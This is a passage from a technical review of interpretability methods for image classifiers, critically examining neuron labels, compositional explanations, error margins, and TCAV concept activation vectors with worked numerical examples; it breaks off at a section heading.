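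Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs behind lower activations, they found, are often very different from those behind the highest ones and cannot be reliably predicted from them. They propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single one, and testing the description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new images.

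Images generated to activate a unit as much as possible have the same weakness, and people often can't interpret them. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 such images per unit. Only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object. For these units, the object viewers named matched the class of the most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

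A direct remedy is to label each part of a unit's activation range separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for locations where the activation lies between two thresholds, so a unit can get one label for its strongest responses and another for its moderate ones.

*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model and an image generator to find labels, still compares its labels with the most activating images as a qualitative check. It also adds a useful test, editing the labelled concept out of a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the unit with that label to nearly zero. This is evidence that the concept, or something removed along with it, activated the unit in those pictures, but it doesn't show what else activates the unit.

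### Units that respond to several things

In 2017, Bau and colleagues described two units of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, one that fires on jets and white ellipsoids and one that fires on horses and dogs, as generalisations of concepts. This seems reasonable for horses and dogs, which are both four-legged animals, and it may be right for the jets too, if the unit responds to smooth pale shapes. It is much harder to say this of a unit that Freiesleben takes from earlier work by Olah and colleagues, because the images generated for it resemble cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Olah and colleagues call this unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure of this from images that may not be representative of the unit.

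Polysemantic units are difficult for any method that gives each unit a one-word label. Suppose horses and dogs each cover 0.5% of the area, and the unit's mask, also 0.5%, lies half on horses and half on dogs. The label "horse" then has an IoU of 0.33 and a precision of 50%, so the unit easily passes as a horse detector even though half of its mask lies on dogs. The label "horse or dog" would have an IoU of 0.50 and a precision of 100%.

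Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow labels that combine concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. They first keep the ten single concepts with the highest IoU for the unit. They then join each of these with every other concept, keep the ten resulting formulas with the highest IoU, and repeat until the formulas contain ten concepts. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

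The main example is unit 106, whose best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. That label was evidently too narrow, because a formula with ten concepts reaches 0.17. The formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields and railings.

Longer formulas fit more easily because there are many more to choose from. There are 1,105 single labels but about 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately. The formulas of up to ten concepts include all the shorter ones, so the best IoU cannot fall as the limit rises. Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant, but an increase was guaranteed whether or not the formulas describe what the units respond to.

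A new concept can raise a formula's IoU even if little of the concept's area lies in the unit's mask. Suppose the current formula has an IoU of 0.05 and the search uses OR to add a concept that doesn't overlap with it. The IoU rises if more than 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of the new concept's area lies in the mask. A concept unrelated to the unit would average 0.5%, so a common one is unlikely to pass this threshold by chance. But many scenes appear in only a few dozen pictures, and strong responses in a few of them are enough. With over a thousand candidates at every step, some will pass by chance. Scoring the formulas on pictures that the search had not used would show how much of the gain is real.

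The content of some formulas is better evidence than the scores. The formula for unit 106 contains eight kinds of sports ground, out of 1,105 possible concepts, which is unlikely to be an accident. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Fifty of the 88 had formulas with related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had unrelated words but, in their view, a common look. They thought the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. The other 10 were narrower than a concept, such as one for water or rivers that are not blue.

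These proportions rest on human judgement of which concepts belong together. A person looking for a common feature in cradles, buses and fire escapes may well find one that the unit ignores. The 31% could also be too high, because a formula with a few accidental terms looks polysemantic even if the unit is not.

The formulas also depend on the search, which keeps only ten candidates at each step and so can drop the beginning of a better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that finds the allowed formula with the highest IoU. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the earlier search's formulas did not have the highest IoU. Even a formula that does can still include some terms by chance.

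### How often a labelled unit fires without its concept

Most research on labels examines what activates a unit. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, argue that this covers only recall, and that researchers must also measure how often a labelled neuron fires on pictures without its concept. They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer. For each neuron, they used a logical reasoning program to find labels, among about two million categories derived from Wikipedia, that separated high-activation pictures from low-activation ones. They then collected new pictures by searching Google Images for the labels.

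The table shows some of the results, with thresholds as percentages of a neuron's maximum activation.

| Label | Neurons | Fires on pictures of the label | Fires on other pictures | Above 20% on other pictures | Above 40% on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
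| skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Neuron 43 fires on nearly every picture of a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a motorway, but it also fires on 85% of pictures of other things. A higher threshold removes most of these false responses. The published tables give the neuron's response rate for central reservations only at activations above zero, so we can't tell how many the higher threshold misses.

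Dalal and colleagues use "error margin" for the rate at which a neuron exceeds a threshold on pictures without its concept. They conclude that when neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, it has detected a buffet, and that this is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow, because the 12.4% is a share of the pictures without buffets, and the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 out of 1,000 pictures show a buffet, a 12.4% rate means the neuron exceeds the threshold on about 123 of the other 990. Even if it also detects all 10 buffets, 92% of its detections are wrong.

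Dalal and colleagues checked the rates on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, after paid annotators had added missing labels. Many rates were lower there. Neuron 43, for example, fired on 45% of the pictures without a central reservation. But at the 20% threshold, the rate for "buffet" doubled to 25.8% and the rate for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. They report that overall the rates held steady or improved, but their overall test included only concepts that had already shown a significant difference in a test designed to find lower rates in ADE20K.

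In the longer study *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) treat a label as confirmed if the neuron fires on at least 80% of the pictures retrieved using that label, however often it fires on other pictures. Twenty labels from the reasoning program passed. On further pictures, 19 of these neurons had significantly higher activations for pictures matching their label than for others. The exception was the neuron labelled "building", which fired on 81% of the pictures of buildings and 73% of the rest.

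Such a test is evidence that a neuron is associated with a label, but the same neuron can pass it with very different labels. Dalal and colleagues also took labels from two other methods, one that matches pictures with common English words and one that asks GPT-4. For neuron 18, the three methods chose "slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery". All three labels were confirmed and passed the significance test. For each label, the neuron also fires on more than two thirds of the pictures without that label, so it can respond more to pictures with any of the three labels and still not detect any of the concepts.

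Dalal and colleagues expected this because a network may spread information over groups of neurons, so they also counted how often several neurons with related labels fire together. If 10 of 1,000 pictures showed skyscrapers, neuron 22 would fire on all 10 and on about 540 others. The four skyscraper neurons would fire together on 8 of the 10 and on about 130 others. Requiring all four to fire removes most of the false responses but misses some skyscrapers, because any one of the four may fail to fire.

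## How TCAV turns example images into a direction and a score

Unlike Network Dissection, which searches for a word to label a given unit, TCAV starts from a word. A user collects pictures that show the concept and uses them to compute a direction in one layer of the network. For each picture of some class, the user then checks whether a small step along that direction would raise the class score. The result is the fraction of pictures for which it would, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates, for example, whether the score for "zebra" is sensitive to stripes.

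### A direction from two sets of images

The user chooses a layer, a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues took their concept pictures from Broden, ImageNet, a collection of labelled faces and an image search engine. A TCAV user needs only a few dozen pictures to test a new concept, whereas Network Dissection can only assign labels that are in its dataset.

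The network converts each picture into the activations of the chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, the user flattens the activation maps into one long vector, which has about 100,000 entries for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. A linear classifier then learns to separate the concept pictures from the random ones. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures and scaled to length 1.

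With 100,000 dimensions and a few hundred pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any set from any other, so its accuracy on the training pictures is uninformative. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures not used for training. Classifiers for colours did well in every layer, while those for objects and people did better in later layers. Kim and colleagues took this as a rough indication of where the network learns each concept, although the probes on random layers show that a classifier can also succeed when the network has learned nothing.

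*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) lists the classifiers in use. The original software defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, and also offers logistic regression. Difference of means is a simpler method that needs no training. It subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures.

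For example, a layer might have two units, one that responds to pale surfaces and one that responds to curved outlines. Pictures of lamps have average activations of (8, 8), and random pictures have (5, 4). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV for "lamp", v = (0.6, 0.8).

### The derivative and the score

Let a(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, and let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes from them for a class k. The sensitivity of this score to the concept is the directional derivative

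S(x) = lim [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. Its product with v gives the rate of change along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this rate is positive:

TCAV score = (number of pictures x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in class k).

Suppose the rest of the network computes the score for "bedroom" as h = 2 × max(0, a₂ − 4) − a₁. Pale surfaces always lower this score, and curved outlines raise it once their activation exceeds 4. Four pictures of bedrooms give these results:

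| Activations | Gradient | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| (3, 5) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
| (8, 6) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
| (7, 2) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | no |

The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75, because a very small step in the lamp direction raises the class score for three of the four bedrooms. It doesn't show that those three contain a lamp, or that the network would misclassify them without one. A longer step can have a different effect. For the last bedroom, any step longer than 4 would raise the class score, because the second activation would by then be well above its threshold. The derivative therefore doesn't predict the effect of adding a lamp to the picture, which has to be tested with an intervention.

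### What counting signs discards

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose the rest of the network in the example were linear, with h = 2a₂ − a₁. The gradient would be (−1, 2) and the derivative 1.0 for every picture, so the TCAV score would be 1. If the weight on curved outlines were 0.76 instead of 2, the derivative would be 125 times smaller, at 0.008, but the score would still be 1. Lowering the weight slightly more, to 0.74, would make the derivative −0.008 and the score 0.

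In GoogLeNet, only an averaging step and one linear layer lie between the last block and the class scores. Any single direction in that block therefore has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 for every class, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. Intermediate values can arise only from averaging over several CAVs. Kim and colleagues observed that the signal for race in the class "ping-pong ball" became stronger in layers closer to the output, and they describe scores in these layers as more direct influence on the prediction. Part of such an increase could occur because less non-linear computation remains after those layers.

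The TCAV score also counts zero derivatives in the same way as negative ones, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. If a step towards the concept raises the class score for 30 of 100 pictures and has no effect on the other 70, the TCAV score is 0.3. Someone who reads values below 0.5 as opposition would conclude that the concept counts against the class, even though it never lowers the class score. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the size of the derivatives, but they report the share of positive ones because it is easy to interpret.

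### Relative CAVs

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs, because both differ from random pictures in much the same way. To distinguish such concepts more finely, Kim and colleagues replace the random pictures with pictures of the other concepts. To get a relative CAV for "striped", they train the classifier on striped textures against a mixture of dotted and meshed ones.

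With difference of means, the relative CAV for stripes against dots is, before scaling, the plain CAV for stripes minus the plain CAV for dots, so any differences from random pictures that the two share cancel out. Suppose that in some picture the derivative is 1.0 along the unscaled striped direction and 1.2 along the dotted one. Both patterns raise the class score, but the derivative along the unscaled relative CAV is −0.2, so the picture counts against stripes. A low relative score therefore means that the concepts used for comparison have more effect, and the concept itself may still be important. With only two concepts, the two relative CAVs point in opposite directions and their scores add up to 1, unless some derivatives are zero.

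Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for their main results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, including those on aprons and ping-pong balls. These results come from comparing sets of pictures they chose, so a different comparison set could change the results.

### The significance test

Even pictures with nothing in common yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a statistical test. They retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, using new random pictures each time, and compute a TCAV score from each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, halving the significance level to correct for testing more than one hypothesis. They report only concepts that pass this test.

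For n scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is t = (m − 0.5)/(s/√n). With 500 runs, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 0.53, this is 0.03/0.0089, or about 3.4. If the true mean were 0.5, the probability of a value this extreme would be about 0.001, so the concept passes. But a mean of 0.53 is practically neutral. With the same spread, any mean above about 0.52 or below 0.48 would pass, and more runs would move these thresholds closer to 0.5. With only 20 runs, the same mean of 0.53 gives a t of 0.67 and fails. Passing is therefore evidence that the mean differs from 0.5, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the class depends on the concept. The mean and spread of the scores are more informative.

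A bigger problem is that the concept pictures stay the same in all 500 runs. Suppose a user takes 50 random photographs and calls them a concept. By chance, their average activations differ a little from those of other random photographs, and this difference is part of every CAV. In the simplest case, the CAV is a difference of means, the rest of the network is linear, and each run uses a new batch of 50 random photographs. A run then scores 1 if the class score is higher at the "concept" average than at the batch average, and 0 otherwise. Since both averages come from 50 photographs from the same pool, the share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For about nine in ten such random "concepts", the share is far enough from 0.5 to pass the test.

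Real networks are more complicated, and the test did remove some results that Kim and colleagues considered spurious. But random concept sets are expected to score 0.5 only on average, not individually. A safer test is to run the whole procedure on several random sets and check whether the concept's score is more extreme than theirs.

### Zebras, dumbbells and captions

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs correspond to the intended concepts. They sorted new pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. With a CAV trained on pictures of chief executives, the three highest-ranked pictures of stripes showed pinstripes, and with one trained on female models, the three highest-ranked pictures of neckties showed women wearing them. They also generated images that strongly activate a CAV, and reported that those for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies resembled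 the concepts. Both checks used only images from the top of the range, which is the kind of evidence that misled people about units.

The class results mostly fit common sense. "Red" was important for fire engines, "Siberian husky" for dogsleds and "striped" for zebras. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always scored highest. These results are reassuring, but they are not a very demanding test of TCAV, because someone could have guessed them without looking at the network.

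Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. Images of dumbbells generated from a network in 2015 had also shown an arm holding the dumbbell. The two findings support each other because they come from different methods. Many training photographs probably showed someone lifting the weights.

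Unlike the work described above, the experiment with captioned photographs compares TCAV scores with an independent measure of what each network relies on, its accuracy on pictures without captions. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the right class, and at 0.3, a random word replaced three captions in ten.

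Kim and colleagues trained one CAV on the pictures of each class and another on captions with all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks did well on images without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions increased with the noise level, and so did the score for the image concept. This is the study's best evidence that TCAV scores can follow what a network relies on, but the experiment is small. Kim and colleagues report results for two classes and four networks, and they judge the match between scores and accuracy by comparing graphs. The two concepts are also far easier to tell apart than, say, stripes and zebras.

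The 50 people who did little better than chance (52% correct) saw saliency maps from two of these networks, those with 0% and 100% noise. Whenever one of the two types of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not. The comparison with TCAV is somewhat uneven because Kim and colleagues read the TCAV scores themselves and did not show them to the participants, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people do with TCAV.

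### The eye-disease model

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to the retina model, which grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as small aneurysms and the scars of laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1 ("mild"), the expected small aneurysms scored high, but so did the type of aneurysm more common at grade 2 ("moderate"). Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

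The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The high score means that a step towards this type of aneurysm raises the model's score for "mild", which on its own would make the model more likely to answer "mild". This could explain the errors if the same step raised the score for "moderate" even more, but a TCAV score covers one class at a time and doesn't measure how much the class score rises. To test the explanation, one could compute the derivative of the difference between the two class scores, or remove the aneurysms from pictures of mild cases and check whether the grade changes. The medical judgement also came from a single doctor. Still, the method worked well here for finding something worth asking a doctor about.

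### How much the random pictures matter

A user who repeats TCAV with different random pictures may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed how this variation depends on the number N of random pictures when the concept pictures stay the same. With the difference-of-means method, the CAV is the concept average minus the random average, and only the random average varies. The variance of an average of N independent pictures is the variance of a single picture divided by N, so doubling N halves the variance of the CAV.

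For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N when N is large. They assume that the random pictures lie on all sides of the concept average, that extreme activations are rare enough, and that the classifier's weights converge to a fixed vector. Their theorem therefore gives the speed of this convergence but does not prove that it happens. They prove a similar result for the SVM. The derivative S(x) is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

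In their experiments with images, they trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of N from 10 to 300, for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where the theory predicts that b is zero. For one of the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, these curves give the following values:

| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of the TCAV score, N = 300 |
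|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

With difference of means, the variance falls at close to the predicted rate. With logistic regression it levels off, and with the SVM, the original default, it falls only a little even with thirty times as many pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau nevertheless describe the decline as roughly 1/N for all methods. SVM training is itself somewhat random, which may partly explain why its variance stays high.

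The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the CAV is stable. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the score's variance fell as N grew, then stopped falling. They attribute this to pictures whose derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV changes their sign. Their argument is intuitive and backed by experiments, but it is not a proof. Only a picture with a derivative of exactly zero would keep changing sign however large N becomes. One with a small positive derivative would eventually settle, but possibly at an N much larger than 300. The remaining variation was small in the ResNet-50. In a small network that predicts incomes from census data, however, the SVM's fitted curve for the concept "female" levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.27, which makes a single score almost worthless.

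To get a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using difference of means with as many random pictures as possible. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random pictures into many modest batches, computing a score for each and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average of s independent scores is 1/s times that of one score. More concept pictures also make the CAV more stable, but Wenkmann and Garreau caution that a large concept set can still represent the concept badly.

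### α-TCAV

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the pictures. They model the estimated derivative for one picture as a true value μ plus noise from the CAV, so the estimate is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Ordinary TCAV counts the picture as 1 if the estimate is positive and as 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is p = Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the variance of the count is p(1 − p). If μ is zero, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25 for every N, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1. Using s batches of N/s pictures divides the variance by s but makes each estimate noisier, which pulls p towards 0.5.

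They propose to replace the 0 or 1 with the smooth value Φ(αS), where S is the estimated derivative and α controls how sharply the value changes around zero. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV. They single out two settings:

- α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ gives the same expected score as averaging over s batches, with a variance that is no larger.
- α† = √N/σ gives the probability that the true derivative is positive, for someone who had no prior expectation about it.

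Both settings use one CAV trained on all the pictures. For N = 400, four batches and a weakly positive derivative with μ/σ = 0.1, their formulas give:

| Method | Mean (variance) for μ = 0 | Mean (variance) for μ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV | 0.50 (0.250) | 0.98 (0.022) |
| TCAV averaged over four batches | 0.50 (0.063) | 0.84 (0.033) |
| α*-TCAV | 0.50 (0.040) | 0.84 (0.017) |
| α†-TCAV | 0.50 (0.083) | 0.92 (0.017) |

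Splitting greatly reduces the variance for the neutral picture, but for the weakly positive one it raises the variance and moves the mean away from the correct answer, 1. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is therefore sound for scores with many borderline pictures but can make other scores worse. Under Schnoor and colleagues' model, α*-TCAV is at least as good as splitting in both cases.

To score a whole class, they divide each picture's derivative by its standard deviation, because the noise differs between pictures, then apply the smooth function and average the results. A picture with a gradient of zero counts as 0.5 instead of 0, which removes one of the defects of the original score. They prove that, for a whole class too, the α* version has the same mean as the batch average and no larger variance or squared error. The proof assumes normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance. Users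 have to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

With the two recommended settings, the score proposed by Schnoor and colleagues measures how certain the sign of the derivative is. They say the score also takes the derivative's size into account, but it does so only relative to the noise. As N grows, the noise shrinks, and even a derivative of 0.008 eventually counts as almost 1, the same as a derivative of 1.0. Someone who wants to know how strongly the class score depends on the concept still has to look at the derivatives themselves.

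Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs with a ResNet-18, using ten attributes and ten species and drawing 250 new CAVs for each setting. α*-TCAV had the lowest variance of the four methods and closely followed the batch average. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the original scores did, so the main practical benefit is knowing how much to trust a score.

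They also compared two ways of computing the direction for an attribute. One subtracts the average of all birds without the attribute from the average of all birds with it. Because some species have the attribute more often than others, this direction may partly encode species. The other method does the subtraction within each species and then averages the results over species. For the same attribute and class, the share of pictures with a positive derivative could differ considerably between the two directions. Using a smoother count or more pictures cannot correct for a direction that partly encodes something else.

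## Whether a concept direction stands for the concept alone

Researchers usually check a concept direction by testing the linear classifier it comes from on new pictures. If the classifier separates pictures with the concept from those without it, they conclude that the direction represents the concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites eight studies from 2018 to 2025 that judge directions by accuracy, and argues that this is unreliable because the classifier may be relying on the concept's usual surroundings.

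### Directions trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, such as a horse, they did the following:

1. Train a linear classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
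4. Test both classifiers on the same 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

They call the direction from step 3 a false-positive CAV. Its training data contained pictures that the first classifier had mistaken for horses, but no actual horses. Averaged over the 148 objects, classifiers trained this way were still 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the standard ones and 50% for guessing. The standard and false-positive directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

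Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the standard classifiers get much of their accuracy from features that merely accompany the objects. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the first classifier selected the pictures used to train the second. If the first direction represented horses perfectly, and the activations of pictures without horses were spread evenly in all directions around their average, the false positives would be the pictures furthest along the horse direction. On average, they would differ from the other pictures only along that direction, so a difference of means would recover it exactly, even though none of the pictures contained a horse. The procedure therefore creates some of the similarity itself, and the comparison with sinks and toilets doesn't correct for this. A better control would start from a classifier trained on two random sets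 of pictures, to measure how much similarity the selection alone creates.

The content of the false positives is more convincing. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that the classifier relied on the sky. Images generated to activate the standard "car" direction contained vegetation and pieces of road. Both became much less prominent when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the component that this direction shared with the false-positive CAV. At a cosine similarity of 0.62, this removes 38% of the direction's squared length. Some of what it removes may belong to the concept, since the false-positive CAV can also contain part of the concept.

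A classifier can pick up such features because many different directions can separate its training pictures when there are far more activations than pictures. With about 100,000 activations and only 100 training pictures, all 148 classifiers separated their pictures perfectly. The direction a user gets depends partly on the training algorithm, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that two common algorithms produced clearly different weights.

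### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared five ways of computing a direction. The first two are the classifier and the difference of means. The third, a segmentation CAV, is trained with outlines of the object so that the weighted sum of activations at each position in the activation maps indicates whether the object covers that position. A mixed CAV averages a classifier CAV and a segmentation CAV, and a joint CAV is trained for both goals at once.

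They also made a translation-invariant version of each, which gives every channel one weight regardless of where in the picture it responds. This is the same as summing each activation map before computing the direction.

Three kinds of metric can measure how well a direction matches its concept. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test pictures whose background has been replaced with a random picture that doesn't contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's output that comes from positions the object covers. Augmentation robustness measures how little the response changes after flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background.

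In the table, the second figure in each cell is for the translation-invariant version.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% / 84.8% | 55.1% / 57.1% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% / 82.3% | 53.5% / 53.9% | 14.3% / 15.5% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% / 72.8% | 59.0% / 60.7% | 23.1% / 22.5% |
| Mixed | 83.1% / 84.8% | 57.1% / 58.6% | 19.3% / 20.5% |
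| Joint | 81.5% / 82.1% | 54.4% / 54.7% | 14.7% / 15.2% |

The standard classifiers do little better than chance on pictures with new backgrounds. Segmentation CAVs lose the least accuracy, but they are the worst at recognising the object in ordinary pictures. Using one weight per channel improves accuracy and hard accuracy for every method, probably because a convolutional network responds to an object similarly wherever it appears. A classifier with separate weights for each position can learn accidental patterns in the training pictures. For "building", many directions gave extra weight to the upper corners, perhaps because sky often appears there.

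The drop in hard accuracy is large, but the background may not be the only cause. ResNet-50 may have trouble recognising an object pasted into an unrelated photograph, in which case no direction could do well. The classifier's threshold could also contribute. If the new backgrounds lowered every response by the same amount, pictures with the object could still score above pictures without it, but nearly all the pictures would fall below the threshold and accuracy would drop to about 50%. Testing the whole network on the same pictures and comparing the ranking of the responses would help separate these causes.

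The segmentation score also needs a baseline. If the contributions were spread evenly over the picture, the score would equal the object's share of the area, so a score of 16% would be barely above the baseline for objects that cover 15% of their pictures. A more serious problem is that a direction can get a high robustness score by being unrelated to the picture. The robustness metric equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the direction and the change in activations when the picture is altered. With 100,000 activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than the standard classifier's 0.938 when the background changes and 0.989 when the picture is flipped.

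One experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues supports the standard methods. A direction for "dog" should affect ImageNet's many dog breeds more than its other classes. They computed TCAV scores for all 1,000 classes, using pictures of dogs. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near 50%. All the methods showed this pattern. A direction that encoded only lawns and sofas would be unlikely to favour dog breeds, so the directions must contain considerable information about dogs.

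Concept directions also contain things other than the concept. Some primate classes also had raised scores, though less so with one weight per channel. In several late layers, scores did not peak for dog breeds, even though classifiers generally become more accurate in later layers. This is a good reason not to choose a layer by accuracy alone.

### Why separating is different from representing

Even with unlimited data and no misleading backgrounds, the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. This is because a classifier's weights have to cancel out whatever else makes the activations vary, as well as pick up the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, drawing on earlier work about brain scans.

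Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to lampshades and bright rooms, and the second responds only to bright rooms. Bright rooms are equally common in photographs with and without lamps. A lamp raises the first activation by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). Within each group of photographs, both activations have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because both depend on brightness.

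The best separating direction w is the one for which Σw is proportional to the difference between the group averages, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. The solution is w = (1, −0.8), since

- first entry of Σw: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36
- second entry of Σw: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0

and (0.36, 0) points the same way as (1, 0). The classifier subtracts the second activation because it measures brightness, which is noise for anyone looking for lamps. This reduces the variance of the response from 1 to 0.36 while the difference between the groups stays at 1. If the activations are normally distributed and the groups equally large, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. But the direction is now 39 degrees away from the concept's true direction, and it contains a unit that doesn't respond to lamps at all. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exact.

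The choice of direction can change the TCAV score. Suppose the network's score for "cellar" depends only on how dark the room is, so its gradient is (0, −1). The derivative along the separating direction, scaled to length 1, is 0.62 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. The user would wrongly conclude that lamps make the network more likely to answer "cellar". The derivative along the difference of means is 0. If the user estimates this direction from samples, the derivative's sign will vary between runs, and the average TCAV score will be near 0.5.

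Pahde and colleagues prove that correlated noise of this kind tilts the directions found by logistic regression and an SVM. In a similar example with two activations, they rotated the noise without changing the concept or the model. The sensitivity measured along the SVM's direction changed with the angle of the noise, but the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero.

The scale of the activations can also distort a concept direction taken from a classifier's weights. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, a lamp's effect on it and the corresponding entry in the difference of means also become 1,000 times larger. In logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, however, the corresponding weight becomes 1,000 times smaller. Putting all activations on the same scale beforehand reduces this error, but Pahde and colleagues say people commonly skip this step.

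The difference of means is exact in the example only because bright rooms are equally common in both groups. If people tended to photograph lamps in darker rooms, this might lower the average of the second activation by 0.5 and that of the first by 0.4. The difference of means would then be (0.6, −0.5), about 40 degrees off, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't correct it. The method removes noise unrelated to the concept but keeps everything that tends to accompany the concept. This fits the results of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, in which the difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy and didn't improve with more training pictures. They point out that if 99 of 100 concept pictures share a misleading feature, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust to it.

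### Pictures with an inserted concept

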